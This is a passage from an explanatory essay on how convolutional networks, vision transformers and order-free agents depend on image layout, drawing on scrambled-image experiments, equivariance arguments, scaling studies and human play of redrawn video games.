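Lahoti and colleagues studied learners that ignore rotations wherever their architecture allows it. They proved that a fully connected network then needs at least on the order of $k^2d$ examples, a locally connected network needs at least $kd$ and at most $k(k+d)$, and a convolutional network needs at most $k+d$. They explain that the fully connected network has to locate the patches and then learn the pattern separately in each one, and that each task multiplies the number of examples needed by $k$. Locality removes the first task, and weight sharing lets the network learn the pattern only once.

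For an 80 by 80 image cut into 256 patches of 25 pixels, these expressions come to about 1.6 million for the fully connected network, between 6,400 and 72,000 for the locally connected one, and 281 for the convolutional one. They leave out constants, logarithms and the strength of the noise, so they don't predict how many images each network would need. The pattern in this task also always falls inside one of the fixed patches, and the windows line up exactly with those patches.

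Weight sharing is useful here because the pattern moves. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) studied a task in which the label depends on a few consecutive inputs at a fixed place. Locality helped, but sharing gave no benefit, since locally connected networks, which don't share weights, did as well as convolutional ones.

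Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, followed training from start to finish instead of only bounding the number of examples. In their model, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed convolutional "teacher" network. Each input has $P$ positions, with $D$ features at each position. When the positions are statistically independent and $D$ is very large, a locally connected student passes through the same stages as a convolutional one but takes exactly $P$ times as long, because each of its filters receives a correction only from its own position, while the shared convolutional filter receives one from every position in each example.

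Neighbouring parts of real images are correlated, which changes the comparison even though the teacher is convolutional. With noisy labels and long training at the same small learning rate, Mori and Weber's formulas give the convolutional student about 3.2 times as much remaining error as the locally connected one. This figure is for six positions, a correlation of 0.5 between them and a teacher of standard size. The convolutional student's shared filter makes related mistakes at every position, which add up when the inputs are correlated, while the locally connected student's separate filters make unrelated mistakes that partly cancel. When Mori and Weber instead chose the best learning rate for each student, the locally connected one was ahead early in training and the convolutional one later.

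So weight sharing can slow learning even on a task that fits it. Mori and Weber gave every pair of positions the same correlation. In a photograph, correlation fades with distance, and they leave that case open. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still describes the theory of why convolutional networks beat fully connected ones as incomplete, and lists among the open questions how the gains from locality compare with those from sharing. Mori and Weber cite a 2021 result by Favero and colleagues on kernel regression, a simplified kind of learner. In that setting, locality determines how fast error falls as examples accumulate, while assuming that position doesn't matter leaves that rate unchanged.

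### Convolutional networks on scrambled images

A fixed scramble makes the layout assumptions wrong while leaving all the information in place. Ivan trained a convolutional network on ordinary images and on images scrambled with one fixed permutation. For comparison, he trained a multilayer perceptron (another name for a fully connected network) built like the convolutional network's own final layers. Besides the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, he used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The best test accuracies were:

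| Images | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The fully connected results agree with the equivariance proof to within a tenth of a percentage point. Ivan used the Adam optimiser and no image augmentation, so the proof's conditions plausibly held. Accuracy on individual classes varied more. On scrambled CIFAR-10, it was 6.9 points lower for birds and 4 points higher for frogs, but separate runs can differ like this without contradicting the proof.

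Scrambling the images lowered the convolutional network's score on CIFAR-10 by 31.6 points, and on all three datasets the network then scored below the fully connected one. Convolution's assumptions therefore hurt on scrambled CIFAR-10, where the final layers would have done slightly better without the convolutional layers in front of them. The difference is only two points, though, and Ivan kept the same settings throughout rather than tuning the network for scrambled images.

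The convolutional network's 57.3% accuracy was still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Ivan explains that applying the same permutation to every image preserves the similarities within a class and the differences between classes. The network also made similar mistakes in both conditions. It was best at ships and cars, and most often confused cats with dogs.

Ivan also varied the amount of scrambling. When he cut the pictures into square tiles and shuffled the tiles, accuracy fell considerably, even with four tiles to a side. When he swapped each pixel with a random one nearby, accuracy fell quickly as the allowed distance grew, until it matched accuracy on fully scrambled pictures.

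In another test, Ivan replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two layers of dilated filters, whose 4 by 4 windows have gaps between the pixels they read and so cover a wider area. This network reached 62% on scrambled CIFAR-10, more than either of the other two networks. Ivan's explanation is that scrambling turns correlations between neighbouring pixels into correlations between distant ones, and a wider window catches more of them. If so, small windows caused much of the accuracy loss on scrambled images.

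### Networks with random spatial filters

Training usually sets the weights inside a convolutional window. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested how much that training matters. They split each convolution into spatial mixing, which combines neighbouring positions within one map, and channel mixing, which combines the values of different maps at the same position. They froze the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing.

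The resulting networks were nearly as accurate as fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. The gap narrowed as the researchers widened the networks. Training only the spatial filters and freezing the channel mixing gave far worse results.

The frozen filters had to differ from one another. Accuracy dropped sharply when every map used the same nine random filters, and it collapsed when each filter only copied its own pixel, so that no information passed between neighbours. Convolution's main advantage in these networks therefore seems to come from combining nearby pixels in many different ways, and training can then select the useful combinations. The frozen networks were also more robust to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it, but this advantage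 disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds of network to resist such attacks.

Cazenavette and colleagues also trained networks to unscramble images that had all been scrambled in the same way. Networks with frozen spatial filters did almost as well as fully trained ones, and the reconstructions were close to perfect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

A convolutional network can undo a scramble, probably because of the border of zeros around the picture. Undoing a scramble means moving each pixel by a different amount, but convolution applies the same operation everywhere, so the network needs a way to tell positions apart. Near an edge, a window reads some of the border's zeros, and over many layers this can give each unit information about its position.

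This result doesn't conflict with Ivan's, because his network was given only a class label for each scrambled image, while these networks were given the unscrambled picture as the right answer. The result shows that a convolutional network can represent the inverse of a scramble and learn it when the training data reveal the layout, but not that it would discover the layout from scrambled images alone.

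### Mirrored and upside-down frames

Reordering a convolutional network's weights can't cancel an arbitrary scramble of the picture, but reordering the weights inside the window can cancel a few special ones, such as mirroring.

Take a row of five pixels, (0, 3, 1, 0, 0), and a two-pixel window with weights (1, 2). Sliding the window along the row gives (6, 5, 1, 0). Now mirror both the row and the window, to (0, 0, 1, 3, 0) and (2, 1). The result is (0, 1, 5, 6), which is the original output in mirror image. In general, if $F$ mirrors a picture, a filter or a map, and $*$ stands for sliding the filter over the picture,

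$$(Fw) * (Fx) = F(w * x).$$

The step that turns negative numbers into 0 treats every position alike, so the next layer also receives a mirrored version of its usual input, which mirrored filters handle in the same way. The fully connected layers at the end only need their columns reordered. The gradients are mirrored too, so the two networks still match after each update, whether the optimiser is plain gradient descent, RMSProp or Adam. If the starting weights in each filter are drawn independently from one distribution, a filter and its mirror image are equally likely. These properties meet the three conditions of Li and colleagues' general theorem, so a convolutional learner does equally well on ordinary and mirrored frames. The same argument applies to frames turned upside down and, if the frames and windows are square, to frames turned on their side.

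Padding and stride can break the symmetry slightly. Stride is the number of pixels the window moves at each step. On a row of 80 pixels, windows of four pixels with a stride of two fit exactly, and mirroring the row maps each window onto another. Windows of five pixels with the same stride leave out the last pixel, so the mirror image of each window lies one pixel away from the nearest window. Uneven padding has a similar effect.

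In Mori and Weber's model, the same symmetry can slow learning down. When the student's window is larger than the teacher's, the right filter can sit at several places inside it. The student initially favours each placement and its mirror counterpart equally, and its error stops falling. The error falls again only once small random differences in the starting weights have grown enough to favour one placement. If the starting weights were perfectly symmetric, the student would stay stuck. Because of this delay, the student needs on the order of $D \log D$ examples, whereas one with the right window size needs on the order of $D$.

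Suppose a convolutional agent learns Pong from frames turned upside down, while the game and its controls stay the same. When the agent chooses "up", its paddle moves down the picture. It has the same chance of learning to play well as an agent that sees the frames the right way up, because each move still has the same effect in the game. It would learn equally well from a game in which dropped objects appeared to rise, because nothing in its architecture favours falling over rising. Swapping the red and green channels makes no difference either, because each filter has separate weights for each colour, and these are also initialised independently. As with scrambling, this applies only to agents trained on the altered frames from the start.

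Convolution builds in which pixels are neighbours, but not which way is up. It also builds in no knowledge of objects. A ball is a small pattern that can occur anywhere, and the network has to learn from rewards that it bounces and that missing it loses the point. The opponent's paddle is also a small local pattern, and convolution gives the agent no reason to follow the ball rather than the paddle, as shown by the agents that lost track of the game when the paddle became invisible.

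## Transformers, order-free agents and pretrained models

A convolutional network has information about image layout built into its wiring. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many vision models, work on tokens, which are lists of numbers of equal length. They have no built-in information about which tokens are neighbours, so designers have to supply it separately. How designers cut the image into tokens and mark each token's position therefore determines how far a transformer's learning depends on layout.

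### From pixels to tokens

A vision transformer, or ViT, typically takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 patches of 16 by 16. It writes the pixel values of patch $i$ as a list $p_i$ and multiplies the list by a table of weights $E$, the same table for every patch. Then it adds a position embedding $e_i$, a list of numbers that belongs to that place in the picture:

$$t_i = E p_i + e_i.$$

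The tokens $t_i$ then go through a series of attention layers, in which each token collects information from the others. From every token, a layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three weight tables that all tokens share. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

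where $d$ is the length of a key. A token takes most from the tokens whose keys match its query. In Pong, the token for a patch with the paddle in it might draw mainly on the token for the patch with the ball.

The indices $i$ and $j$ only label the tokens in this formula, so reordering the tokens reorders the outputs without changing their values. The network then computes its answer from the average of the outputs, or from one extra token that has collected information from all the patches. Without position embeddings, a ViT would therefore give the same answer for every arrangement of the patches.

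### Which scrambles a new vision transformer would not notice

Suppose the network learns its position embeddings, and their initial values are i.i.d., as are the initial entries of $E$. Then the equivariance argument for fully connected networks also applies here for two kinds of scramble.

A row of six pixels can be cut into patches of two, (a b)(c d)(e f). Reordering the patches gives (e f)(a b)(c d). If the position embeddings move with their patches, the network receives the same tokens in a new order and gives the same answer. Swapping the two pixels inside every patch gives (b a)(d c)(f e), and swapping the two columns of $E$ cancels this change. In both cases, the rearranged starting values are as likely as the original ones and the updates rearrange in the same way, so the network learns equally well.

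If we swap the pixels in only the first patch, giving (b a)(c d)(e f), the network cannot cancel the swap by changing $E$, because it applies the same $E$ to every patch.

So reordering whole patches, applying the same shuffle inside every patch, or doing both does not affect how a new ViT learns. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 10⁸⁷³ such scrambles. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²¹⁴⁰⁶⁴ ways to reorder all 50,176 pixels, so a scramble picked at random will almost certainly affect learning.

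Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2025), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, trained a ViT from scratch on ImageNet images in which they had swapped random pairs of pixels. They made the same swaps in every training and test image, before cutting the images into patches.

| Pairs of pixels swapped | Share of all pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 81.9% |
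| 10,000 | 39.9% | 80.5% |
| 20,000 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6% |

The network's accuracy fell little until almost every pixel had moved. With 20,000 swaps, about a fifth of the pixels in each patch were still in place, which probably gave the network a coarse version of the picture. Accuracy also depended on how far the pixels moved. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed those 20,000 swaps only between close neighbours, accuracy stayed at about 82%.

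A scramble that keeps changing does far more damage than these fixed ones, even if it moves only whole patches. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) trained a transformer that reads an image in segments and gave it a new random patch order for every batch. The model reached 39.07% accuracy on ImageNet, 15.25% below the worst fixed order tested.

### Fixed and relative position codes

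Some vision transformers use fixed position codes made of sine and cosine waves, which change smoothly across the picture. Nearby patches therefore have similar codes, so the network starts out with information about which patches are close together. Reordering the patches generally affects learning, because training can't rearrange the fixed codes to match. Applying the same shuffle inside every patch does not, because that involves only $E$.

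The choice of position codes hardly matters for naming the object in a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues got 82.7% with fixed codes, 82.8% with learned ones and 81.2% with none, so most ImageNet photographs are evidently recognisable from their patches in any order. Position matters more in Pong, because the agent needs to know where the ball is.

Many newer models use rotary codes, which mark relative position. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that these codes rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column, so the match between two patches depends on the offset between them. Randomly reordering the patches changes these offsets, and no rearrangement of the weights can cancel the change.

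Mirroring the picture is an exception. For one pair of numbers in the query and key, the match is $q^\top R(\theta\Delta)\,k$, where $R(\theta\Delta)$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta\Delta$ and $\Delta$ is the number of columns between the patches. Mirroring turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$. If $F$ flips the sign of the second number in the pair, then

$$(Fq)^\top R(-\theta\Delta)\,(Fk) = q^\top R(\theta\Delta)\,k.$$

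The network can therefore cancel the mirroring by flipping the signs of some of its query and key weights. Starting weights are usually symmetric about zero, and neither plain gradient descent nor Adam is sensitive to sign flips. Mirroring also shuffles the pixels inside each patch, but it does so the same way in every patch, so $E$ absorbs the change. Because the architecture of a transformer that relies only on rotary codes distinguishes near from far but not left from right, it learns equally well from mirrored pictures, as does a convolutional network.

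### One token per pixel

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the patches and made every pixel a token with its own learned position embedding. By the argument above, any reordering of the pixels has a matching reordering of the position embeddings. Pixel layout therefore has as little effect on this transformer as on Karpathy's fully connected agent, provided that any scrambling comes after augmentation.

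It nevertheless did slightly better than transformers of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels:

| Test | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small model | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, small model | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet at a lower resolution, base model | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet at a lower resolution, large model | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The pixel version also estimated the depth of indoor scenes more accurately, with a typical error of 0.72 against 0.80, although that task depends heavily on spatial relations.

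In Ivan's tests, a fully connected network reached only 59.3% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of CIFAR-100's hundred. The training recipes and network sizes differed too much for an exact comparison, but a network that doesn't know the pixel layout clearly need not perform poorly. Li and colleagues' lower bound for their texture task is consistent with this. It covers every permutation-equivariant learner, including this transformer, but for a picture of 1,024 pixels it is only about 102 examples, and CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images.

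The most likely reason for the transformer's advantage is weight sharing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it applies the same weights to every pixel, so it learns only a position embedding separately for each location. They think weight sharing also explains why scrambling the pixels hurt the patch-based ViT so badly, because $E$ is useful only if a given position within a patch means the same thing in every patch. Augmentation may also have helped, since the usual ViT training recipes include it and it adds knowledge of the layout through the data.

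Using pixels instead of patches as tokens takes much more computation, because attention compares every token with every other. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, which require about 38,000 comparisons per layer, while its 50,176 pixels require about 2.5 billion. Nguyen and colleagues present their network as a way to study the question and do not recommend it for applications.

### An agent whose inputs can change places during a game

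All the learners described so far need the scramble to stay the same from the start of training. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Yujin Tang and David Ha built an agent that keeps working when the order of its inputs changes during a game.

Every input, whether a sensor reading or a patch of the screen, goes to its own copy of one small module. All the copies have the same weights, and none of them receives any information about where its input comes from. Each copy turns its input into a key and a value, and an attention layer pools them. The queries in this layer are fixed and do not depend on the inputs, so each pooled output has the form

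$$m_i = \sum_j \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j,$$

where $\sigma$ turns a match into a weight. Reordering the inputs only changes the order in which the terms are added, so $m_i$ stays the same. An ordinary policy network then chooses the action from these outputs.

Each module has to infer which sensor it is connected to. In a simulated robot, many sensors are hard to tell apart because they report joint angles and speeds that have the same range and change in similar ways. Tang and Ha therefore gave each module a memory of its recent input and added the agent's previous action as a second input. A module whose reading changes whenever the agent moves a certain joint is probably connected to that joint.

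They tested the design on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with a simulated four-legged "ant", driving a car around a track seen from above, and Pong. The scores are averages over at least 100 games. For the last column, the inputs changed places every 25 steps.

| Task | Inputs | Ordinary agent, usual order | Ordinary agent, shuffled | Order-free agent, shuffled once | Order-free agent, reshuffled |
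|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 readings | 593 | 38 | 471 | 107 |
| Ant | 28 readings | 2,700 | 232 | 2,576 | 2,053 |
| CarRacing | 256 patches | 901 | – | 801 | 732 |
| Pong | 196 patches | – | – | 21 | −20 |

The order-free agent scored a little less than the ordinary one when the inputs stayed in order, partly because its modules take some time at the start of each game to identify their inputs. The ordinary agents failed when their inputs were shuffled. In CartPole, the order-free agent also handled five extra inputs of pure noise, scoring 461. The score of an ordinary agent trained with ten inputs fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced five of them.

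In CarRacing, Tang and Ha replaced the grass beside the track with each of four unfamiliar images. Their order-free agent scored between 171 and 661, while the ordinary agent's scores were all negative. A rival method that randomises the agent's visual input during training did better than the order-free agent on one image and about as well on another, so this robustness doesn't require an order-free design.

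Pong was the hardest case to train. Tang and Ha trained the order-free agent to copy the choices of an ordinary agent from 1,000 recorded runs, a method called behavioural cloning, instead of having it learn by playing. They also arranged the pooled outputs in a 20 by 20 grid and passed them to a convolutional network, which worked better than a fully connected one. The agent won 21–0 on shuffled screens. Its average lead fell to 18 points when the patches changed places every 500 steps, and it lost by an average of 10 when they changed every 100 steps.

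The other three agents learned by an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly different sets of weights and moves towards the ones that score best. On 256 processors, training took three days for CartPole, five for Ant and ten for CarRacing. The CartPole agent needed about 57 million games and the CarRacing agent about 16 million. Tang and Ha say they did not try to make training efficient, so the design may need less training than this. Cloning the Pong agent took one day on a single graphics processor, not counting the time spent training the agent it copied.

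### What an invariant network gives up

A permutation-equivariant learner produces a different network for each scramble, and each network is fitted to the order it was trained on. A trained permutation-invariant network $f$ gives the same output for every order of its input $x$, so $f(Px) = f(x)$ for every scramble $P$.

Permutation invariance is a much stronger requirement, and it discards information. An invariant network's output can depend on which values occur in the input and how often, but not on where they occur. In Karpathy's difference image, a ball near the top of the screen and a ball near the bottom produce the same numbers in different places. If his network had been invariant, it would have had to treat the two frames alike, so it could not have played Pong.

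The CartPole and Ant agents recover some of this information from how each input changes over time. Tang and Ha used a linear formula to reconstruct the five CartPole readings from the pooled outputs, and it accounted for 23% to 62.6% of the variation, depending on the reading.

Pong shows the limits of the approach more clearly. Each input is a patch of 6 by 6 pixels over four successive frames, so the layout inside a patch is intact. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels worked to some extent, and single pixels failed. But if a ball is crossing an otherwise empty patch, putting it exactly one patch higher only swaps that patch with an empty one. The agent receives the same collection of patches and has to treat the two situations alike.

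The agent wins anyway, so it must get the ball's height indirectly. Rallies against the built-in opponent may repeat so closely that the agent can follow a familiar sequence of moves. That would also fit its collapse under frequent reshuffling, because a reshuffle could briefly mix old and new positions in the stacked frames and break the sequence. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat the perfect score as proof that the agent reconstructs the whole screen.

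### Layout and object knowledge from training data

Training data can supply knowledge that the architecture lacks. For example, a programmer who knows how the pixels are laid out can add shifted copies of the training images, and training on them puts that knowledge into the network's weights.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), researchers trained plain transformers on augmented sets of points in space. The networks learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale more efficiently than combinations of these changes. The paper concludes that augmentation is a better substitute for building symmetry into the architecture for some kinds of change than for others.

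Pretraining gives a transformer much more prior knowledge. It ties the weights to particular places in the picture, as it does in a fully connected network, so scrambling the picture affects a transformer that starts a new task from those weights. If the pretraining pictures had captions, the weights also encode object semantics, such as what a key looks like and that keys go with doors. They do not specify the intended referent, because the pictures do not show what a designer will want from an agent in a later task.

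*Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) trains models directly on layout. Each of 118,000 photographs is cut into nine tiles, the tiles are shuffled, and the model must give their original arrangement. Nine tiles can be arranged in 362,880 ways, so a model can succeed only by learning how the parts of a scene usually fit together.

### Pretrained models on scrambled pictures

A vision-language model passes an image through a vision transformer and hands the resulting tokens to a language model, which answers questions in words. In *SelfThinker*, Chen and Huang (2026) tested how several such models handle scrambled pictures. The models included BAGEL-7B, which can both read and generate images, and SelfThinker, which they had trained from a descendant of BAGEL. They either cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them or scrambled all the pixels.

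| Model and test | Real picture | 2×2 tiles | 4×4 tiles | 16×16 tiles | Pixels scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL-7B, CV-Bench-2D | 62.5% | 46.9% | 42.8% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| SelfThinker, CV-Bench-2D | 83.4% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 32.5% |
| BAGEL-7B, MMVP | 66.0% | 59.0% | 52.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| SelfThinker, MMVP | 78.0% | 75.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 46.0% |

CV-Bench-2D tests questions about the number and arrangement of objects, and MMVP uses two-choice questions about visual details. SelfThinker did no better with scrambled pixels than with no picture. In a version of the test with less room for reasoning, it scored 32.4% on CV-Bench-2D with scrambled pixels and 33.9% with a plain grey image.

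Scrambling clearly affects these models, but Chen and Huang scrambled the pictures only after training, which would hurt almost any trained network that isn't permutation-invariant, including Karpathy's. The results are therefore evidence about the learned weights, not the architecture. Shuffling the tiles also changes the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate, and these changes may account for part of the drop on CV-Bench-2D.

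The effect of shuffling depends heavily on where in the model it happens. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, another vision-language model, after the vision transformer had processed them. Accuracy on CV-Bench-2D fell only from 56.59% to 56.26%, and the largest drop on four tests was 2.74 points. They conclude that the language model processes the image largely as an unordered bag of tokens.

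That conclusion needs some care because the vision transformer has already mixed position information into each token, so shuffling the tokens afterwards doesn't remove it. The tests were also undemanding. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with one token for the whole image instead of 576, its performance fell by at most 8.5%. Cui and colleagues cite a test in which shuffling LLaVA's tokens does sharply reduce accuracy. It uses artificial pictures in which the objects themselves give no hints.

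Cui and colleagues investigated how models tell left from right. They mirrored only the horizontal position codes inside the vision transformer, without moving any pixels. Three models then gave the answer for the mirrored picture on 84.3% to 93.2% of left–right questions. Mirroring the language model's own horizontal position codes changed at most 2.8% of answers to questions that a model had answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored picture.

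With only two possible answers, any disturbance of the position codes will produce some of these reversals, and random reorderings of the codes did flip many answers. But reorderings that reversed the order of the two objects flipped answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that kept it. The models therefore seem to get direction at least partly from the position codes. One of the three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, uses rotary codes in its vision transformer. These codes favour neither direction on their own, so the model must have learned in training which direction is called "left".

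### Does built-in structure still help at scale?

If data can supply the layout, designers may not need to build it in. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for leaving it out in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods using growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. According to the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), Sutton's view is that building knowledge into an architecture can bring quick gains but holds back the progress that comes from scaling up general-purpose architectures.

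The history of computer vision partly supports him. Nguyen and colleagues note that convolution's early advantage over the ViT disappears with enough data, and that its assumptions eventually become restrictive. Even in molecular research, where the symmetry is exact because a molecule has the same energy however it is turned, the tutorial reports a trend towards relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry.

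A correct assumption might still do harm, for several reasons. Networks with strict symmetry can be hard to train, according to work that the tutorial cites. They may also be unable to compute some useful functions. *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) proves that attention with built-in symmetry can't represent every symmetric function that unconstrained attention of the same kind can. Many symmetries also hold only approximately in practice, and *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) warns that enforcing these strictly can be detrimental.

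Other experiments, which measure how error falls as models grow, favour built-in symmetry. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with and without built-in symmetry to predict how rigid bodies interact. The symmetric models needed less data. Data augmentation closed that gap if the ordinary models trained for long enough, but the symmetric models were still better at every computing budget tested.

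Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the forces between atoms and found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. Error fell roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of compute, and the symmetric networks had a larger exponent $\alpha$. Suppose, with invented figures, that the exponent were 0.3 for a symmetric network and 0.2 for an ordinary one. The ordinary network would need 10⁶ units of compute to match the symmetric one at 10⁴, and 10⁹ to match it at 10⁶. If that pattern continued, scaling up would never make the symmetry redundant, contrary to what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

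Combining learned symmetry with a little built-in structure may work best. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers learn approximate symmetry well from augmentation, and that adding minimal built-in structure makes them more stable and accurate.

The evidence for built-in structure comes from physics, where the symmetry is exact and can safely be built into a network. Pictures are less regular, since an object's position matters for some tasks and not for others. The assumption most often built into vision models is that neighbouring pixels belong together. The most direct evidence on this assumption comes from the pixel transformer, which did slightly better without it on pictures of the same size.

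The result reverses when the number of tokens is fixed. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a transformer 196 tokens per picture. It reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet when each token was a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, but only 63.4% when each token was a single pixel, because the picture then had to shrink to 14 by 14 pixels. Designers therefore have a good reason to keep patches even if a transformer can learn without them.

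## What people know about a game before they play it

Scrambling a frame hides its layout. A researcher can instead keep the layout and redraw the objects, so that keys no longer look like keys and enemies no longer look dangerous. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* to measure how much people rely on prior knowledge.

One experiment used a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess using platforms and ladders while avoiding fire and angry pink creatures. Forty people played it without instructions and took just under a minute, or about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played the same game redrawn with textures that gave no hint of what anything was, and took about two minutes, or 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

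### One platform game, redrawn

The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. Touching an enemy, jumping on a spike or falling off the bottom starts the game again. Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. The players knew that the arrow keys were the controls, but not what the goal was. They had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar if they finished. These are the averages:

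| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Masked semantics | Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Swapped semantics | Dangers looked pleasant, useful things looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Hidden objects | Dummy blocks surrounded the real ones | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
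| Masked affordances | Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Masked similarity | As above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Changed ladders | Climbing took alternate left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All of the visual cues masked | Objects, semantics, affordances and similarity | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Evidently, seeing a key and a door had been enough for people to guess what the designer wanted.

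In the swapped version, the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Removing the familiar pictures had added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and replacing them with misleading ones added another 1.8 minutes.

Plain blocks still stood out from the background, so players went to investigate them. The researchers removed this clue by covering every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing. The average time rose to 7.7 minutes. Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating therefore helped people more than knowing what the objects were.

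An affordance is something an object allows you to do, such as stand on a platform or climb a ladder. When the researchers filled the empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders, players were slow at first but progressed quickly once they worked out which texture was solid. When every platform and ladder had its own texture, nothing players learned at the bottom of the screen helped them at the top, so they were slow all the way up.

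When all these cues were masked at once, people moved almost at random, and many said they could only solve the game by memorising it. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty because it leaves out the people who quit.

Dubey and colleagues also changed the physics and the controls but left the pictures alone. In one version they turned the whole window by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, and in another they reversed the arrow keys. Each change raised the average time to about three minutes. The researchers then themselves played a version with reversed gravity, randomly reassigned keys and no visual cues. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

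The ranking of the visual cues resembles the order in which infants acquire the same knowledge. According to the developmental studies that Dubey and colleagues cite, two-month-olds already expect objects to move as connected wholes. They begin sorting things by similarity at three to five months, and they rapidly recognize particular objects at about 18 to 24 months. With so few items to rank, the match could be a coincidence.

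### The agent on the same changes

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning agent with no prior knowledge on games with similar changes. The larger game was too hard for any agent of the time, so they made versions of the robot and princess game with masked semantics, hidden objects, masked affordances and masked similarity.

The game's only reward came at the end, and A3C, a standard algorithm, did not come close to finishing the game within 10 million steps. The study therefore used a curiosity-driven algorithm, which gives the agent an extra reward for outcomes it failed to predict. The agent's network was convolutional.

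Masking the semantics, the objects or the affordances made no significant difference to the agent. Dubey and colleagues conclude that people slowed down because they could no longer use their knowledge, not because the pictures had become more complex. The evidence for this is a little thin, because each figure for the agent is the mean of five successful runs. Such a mean would not show whether a change made failed runs more common, and five runs can reveal only a fairly large effect.

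The equivariance proof for scrambled pixels does not cover these versions, because redrawing a key changes the pixel values instead of moving them. The evidence that redrawing did not affect the agent is therefore experimental. It probably had no effect because the agent had never seen a key before, so a picture of one was no more informative than a red block.

The proof does cover the two changes that Dubey and colleagues tried only on people. Rotating a square frame by a quarter turn doesn't affect how easily a convolutional network with square windows learns. Reversing the arrow keys only swaps the network's outputs, and the random starting weights aren't biased toward any output. An agent trained from scratch should therefore learn both versions as easily as the original, whereas people took over a minute longer.

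Masking the similarity between objects did slow the agent, which needed nearly twice as many interactions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional network, whose weight sharing helps less when no two platforms look alike. A fully connected network should be affected less, but they did not test one. The curiosity reward could also be responsible, since it depends on a network that must learn to predict the next events from the frames.

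### What the assumptions save and what they cost

In the small game, people needed about 1,300 times fewer inputs than the agent, and still about 600 times fewer after the redrawing. So recognising the objects accounts for only about a factor of two. The rest must come from more general knowledge, such as that things fall and that games have goals, or from better ways of learning from each attempt.

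Players could also correct wrong assumptions quickly in the platform game. A player who mistook the spikes for ice cream died, started again and avoided them. The average player of the swapped version still finished in about six minutes.

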